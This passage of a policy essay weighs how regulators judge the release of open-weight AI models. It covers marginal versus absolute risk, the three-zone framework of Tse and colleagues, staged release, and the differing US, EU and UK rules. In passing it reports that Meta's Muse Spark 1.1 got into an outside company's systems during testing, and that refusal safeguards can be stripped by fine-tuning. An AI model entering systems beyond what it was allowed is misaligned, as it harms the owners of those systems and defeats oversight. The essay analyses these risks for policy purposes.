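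They also did not modify the other open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the comparison may exaggerate what gpt-oss added. That is the safer error for a release decision, but it does not correct any underestimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms.

OpenAI could add safeguards to o3 if the model proved more capable than expected, but it could not add them to published copies of gpt-oss. A score just below High is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Tse and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight releases.

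Outsiders can repeat much of OpenAI's work now that the weights are public, which they could not do with a closed model. But their findings would come too late to affect the release. The method still provides much better evidence than a refusal rate. Its main practical drawback is that a small developer may not be able to afford to attack its own model on this scale.

### The 2024 test and its moving baseline

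In 2024, US government policy on open-weight models was based on marginal risk. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of a report published that year, found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out future restrictions. The agency wanted the government to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance which responses to consider. The government could consider restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this monitoring.

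It also proposed measuring the "policymaking runway", the time it takes for a new ability in a leading closed model to appear in an open-weight one. Restrictions work best during this period, because an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it is in a published model.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only months, at least in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The gap had held roughly steady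 as both kinds of model became more capable, and few legislatures could pass a law within five months of first seeing a new ability.

This changes the result of a marginal-risk test. In 2024, an open-weight model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5 would have greatly increased what the public could do. A similar model published in December 2026 would add little, because people can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The second model would pass a test that the first would have failed, although it is just as dangerous and no authority has decided that this level of danger is acceptable. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models had a similar weakness, but Anthropic could still withdraw Fable 5.

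### How small additions become a large total

The earlier example of four open-weight models showed how small additions add up. The invented sequence below uses dates and new numbers to show how a regulator could respond. Each model comes from a different developer. At the start, people using AI carry out two serious attacks a year. The regulator allows any release that adds fewer than five attacks a year compared with the best model already available.

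| Release | Attacks per year afterwards | Added to the previous level | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, January | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B, April | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Model C, July | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Model D, October | 18 | 4 | 16 |

All four models pass, and in nine months the number of attacks rises ninefold. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every release with the number of attacks at the start of the year and allowing a total increase of, say, ten. Models A and B would then pass and model C would fail, although it adds no more than A did. C's developer would have reason to feel unfairly treated, but a limit on the total increase can only work by blocking some releases.

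The developer also has a better argument: refusing model C would change very little. If D's developer is going to publish in October anyway, withholding C for the three months until then would prevent one attack, at a rate of four a year, and would deprive legitimate users of the model for the same period. This is a good argument for a single developer in a close race.

The argument is weaker when a developer has a long lead. If nobody could match model C for two years, withholding it would prevent eight attacks. The argument also depends on D arriving on the same date either way, but developers learn from each other's published models, so withholding C might delay D. It is also a weak argument against a rule that binds every developer. If both C and D stayed unpublished, the public would avoid seven attacks in the first year and eight in each later year. Regulators therefore have a reason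 to seek agreement across countries, since if only one government refuses a release, the next developer may still be free to publish elsewhere.

Actual releases have been less regular. In November 2025 CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but stayed far behind the top US models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The next step was much larger. According to the House committee, an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's first Mythos model. Kimi K3 had built none on ExploitBench in July. The evaluators used different tests, so their results cannot be added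 together, but a regulator that compared each model only with the one before it would have missed part of the rise.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any single clear jump, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### A framework with three zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 tries to adapt ordinary risk management to models that developers cannot withdraw after release. Its contributors come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and from Z.ai, one of China's main open-weight developers, which therefore helped write guidance for judging its own releases.

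| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the platforms that host the model | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

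To place a model in a zone, assessors consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. They judge all four together under the framework, which sets no numerical limit, so two assessors could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Including society's defences makes sense because a hacking tool does less damage once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. It also means a model can change zones while its abilities stay the same.

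A developer can rely on refusals to meet the condition for the green zone only if the refusals would survive a serious attempt to remove them. Assessors are supposed to try a wide range of modifications, with full access to the weights and the model's internal states, and to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the model. The authors report that current safeguards typically fail somewhere in that range, and that some evaluation methods make them look more durable than they are. They cite *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which treats both durable safeguards and reliable tests of them as unsolved problems. In practice, a very capable model can reach the green zone only if it lacks dangerous knowledge or if society is well prepared for it.

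One part of the framework again relies on a moving baseline. It calls for the most intensive testing of models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter testing of those that fall well below them. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model of a given ability would need less testing each year. But the public cannot freely use the full abilities of the best closed models, so their progress doesn't make an open release safer.

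### What staged release can achieve

For the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues suggest arrangements between closed and fully open, including access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, and a hosted service while evaluation continues. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had also argued in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) against treating release as a choice between open and closed.

Some of these arrangements let the developer keep control of the weights, while others only limit how many people have them. If a developer lets 50 approved users download a model, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 40% in the first year and 78% over three years. If the developer hosted the model instead, these users would have no weights to leak, but they could not study or adapt the model as freely.

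The framework's main example of staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The timing suggests that this was the model whose ability to build exploits an American developer compared with that of Mythos. If so, a careful staged release still gave the public an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

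Z.ai may still have been right to publish. Defenders had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws since April, and Z.ai's partners had extra time with GLM-5.3. But a delay reduces the risk only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose publishing a model immediately would lead to 20 attacks in a year, and partners can fix the flaws behind eight of them during an eight-week trial. Publishing after the trial would still lead to 12 attacks. A developer with a limit of ten a year would have to keep the weights private for longer. The framework doesn't define what result would justify ending the trial.

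### What the public gains

A regulator that considered only attacks would reject many releases that do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings, and AISI uses them for some of its own safety research. Hospitals and banks can run a model without sending data to its developer, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Users can also keep running an open-weight model after its developer or a government shuts down a service. Anthropic's customers lost access to a model through such a shutdown in June.

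The price difference can be large. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help a small company test its defences, but they also help an attacker keep trying.

These benefits should count in the decision, but they should be measured against the same baseline as the risks. If a good open-weight model is already available for private use, the benefit of the next one is only its improvement over that model. A developer that measures risks against the latest release and benefits against a world with no open models will make almost any release look worthwhile.

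### How governments treat open-weight models

The US framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy. The framework's coverage was still unclear in October because its text was unpublished, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. When the exemption became known in August, open-weight models were well behind the best American models, which made it easier to defend, but that defence had weakened by December.

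*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example of the inconsistency. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, the successor would escape review because its weights would be published, even though publishing them makes the model impossible to recall.

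Opponents of including open-weight models in a review argue that it would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too. This is true, but a closed model's developer can still monitor its users and repair the safeguards. A better reply is that reviewers should test the open-weight model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Ordinary users also mostly don't modify a model, so reviewers can usefully check whether the original version causes harm by accident.

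The second objection is that nobody could enforce a ban on a model after publication. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. Such a ban would probably deter companies and casual users, but it would do less to stop a foreign government or criminal group that already has a copy. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

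The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but neither had the legal power to stop the release. 36氪's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026) dates the release to 28 July, Beijing time. The institutes tested the hosted version and did not report any attempt to train it further for hacking, so their scores do not measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

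In the European Union, the duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider under the EU rules if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule could bind a company that builds a product on Kimi K3, but a criminal who removes the model's safeguards will not report to the AI Office. The Commission's power to order a recall is also much weaker for open-weight models. An order could stop the developer from offering the model in Europe, and perhaps lead hosting platforms to remove it, but private copies would keep working. The AI Office would therefore need to examine a dangerous open-weight model before publication, but the Code does not require the developer's report until release day.

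Britain has the same timing problem and fewer powers. The business committee found that the country has no power to halt deployment, but such a power would be of little use against published weights unless developers had to notify someone before release.

The House committee's report, written with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and published on 20 November, is mainly about American companies' dependence on Chinese open-weight models. Companies have adopted these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash thinks replacing one of its models could take six months. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building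 American open models to compete with them (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

Those measures could protect American companies from hidden flaws or a sudden change in licence terms. They would not prevent misuse, because an attacker can download a Chinese model whether or not Airbnb uses it. The report describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A marginal-risk test would need to establish whether the attacker would have failed without the tool, which is unclear.

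American open-weight models might reduce dependence on China, but they would also add to the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw. An article in Just Security argues for accepting this because stopping American releases would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a good reason for the United States to keep publishing models about as capable as those already available, but a much weaker reason to publish one well ahead of every Chinese open-weight model, because attackers could not get the same help elsewhere.
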